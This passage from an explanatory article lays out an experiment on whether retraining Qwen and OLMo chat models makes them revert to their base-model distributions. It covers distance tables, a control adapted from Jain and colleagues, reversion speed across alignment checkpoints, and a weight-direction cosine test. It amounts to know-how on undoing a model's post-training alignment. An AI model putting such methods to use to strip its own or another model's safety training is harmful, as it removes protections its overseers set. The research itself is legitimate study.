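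4. Calculate each model's exact probabilities for the 30 numbers, and run the plot and surname tests on prompts unlike the training text.

| Comparison on numbers | If the old distribution returns | If the models learn a new, shared one |
|---|---|---|
| Each retrained chat model and its own base | Close to 0 | The two distances add up to at least 0.41 |
| The two retrained chat models | About as far apart as the two bases | Close to 0 |

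A drop in Qwen's preference for 17 wouldn't be enough, since the training might just flatten the distribution. The probabilities of the other 29 numbers also have to return to their base-model values. The verdict also depends on step 3. If training on the documents moves the Qwen base model by 0.10, and the retrained chat model ends up 0.10 from the original base but only 0.02 from the retrained base, the method has recovered the base model and the documents have then shifted it.

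Jain and colleagues' control has to be adapted because every chat model has a base distribution. The tester can instead train the Qwen chat model on samples from its own base model in one run and from the OLMo base model in another. If the chat model still stores its old distribution, it should learn to match Qwen's base distribution much faster than OLMo's.

According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Ji and colleagues' theory also predicts that models with deeper alignment will revert faster. The tester can check this by running the same training from each of OLMo 2's post-training checkpoints and comparing how quickly they revert.

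The weights offer a further check. Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the change during retraining ran along the line of the original edit, and found that nearly all of it did. For a chat model, the tester can calculate

$$\cos\phi = \frac{(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{chat}}) \cdot (\theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{chat}})}{\|\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{chat}}\|\;\|\theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{chat}}\|}$$

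using only the layers that the training changed. A value near 1 means that the weights moved straight back towards the base model's, and a value near 0 means that they moved in an unrelated direction. A low value wouldn't rule out recovery, because different weights can produce the same probabilities, which is all that Morris claims for his model.

Morris's run took four days on eight high-end GPUs, so a university group could probably afford this experiment. He told VentureBeat that he planned to try the extraction on Qwen's chat models next. He could measure the error directly for any chat model whose base model Qwen has also released.
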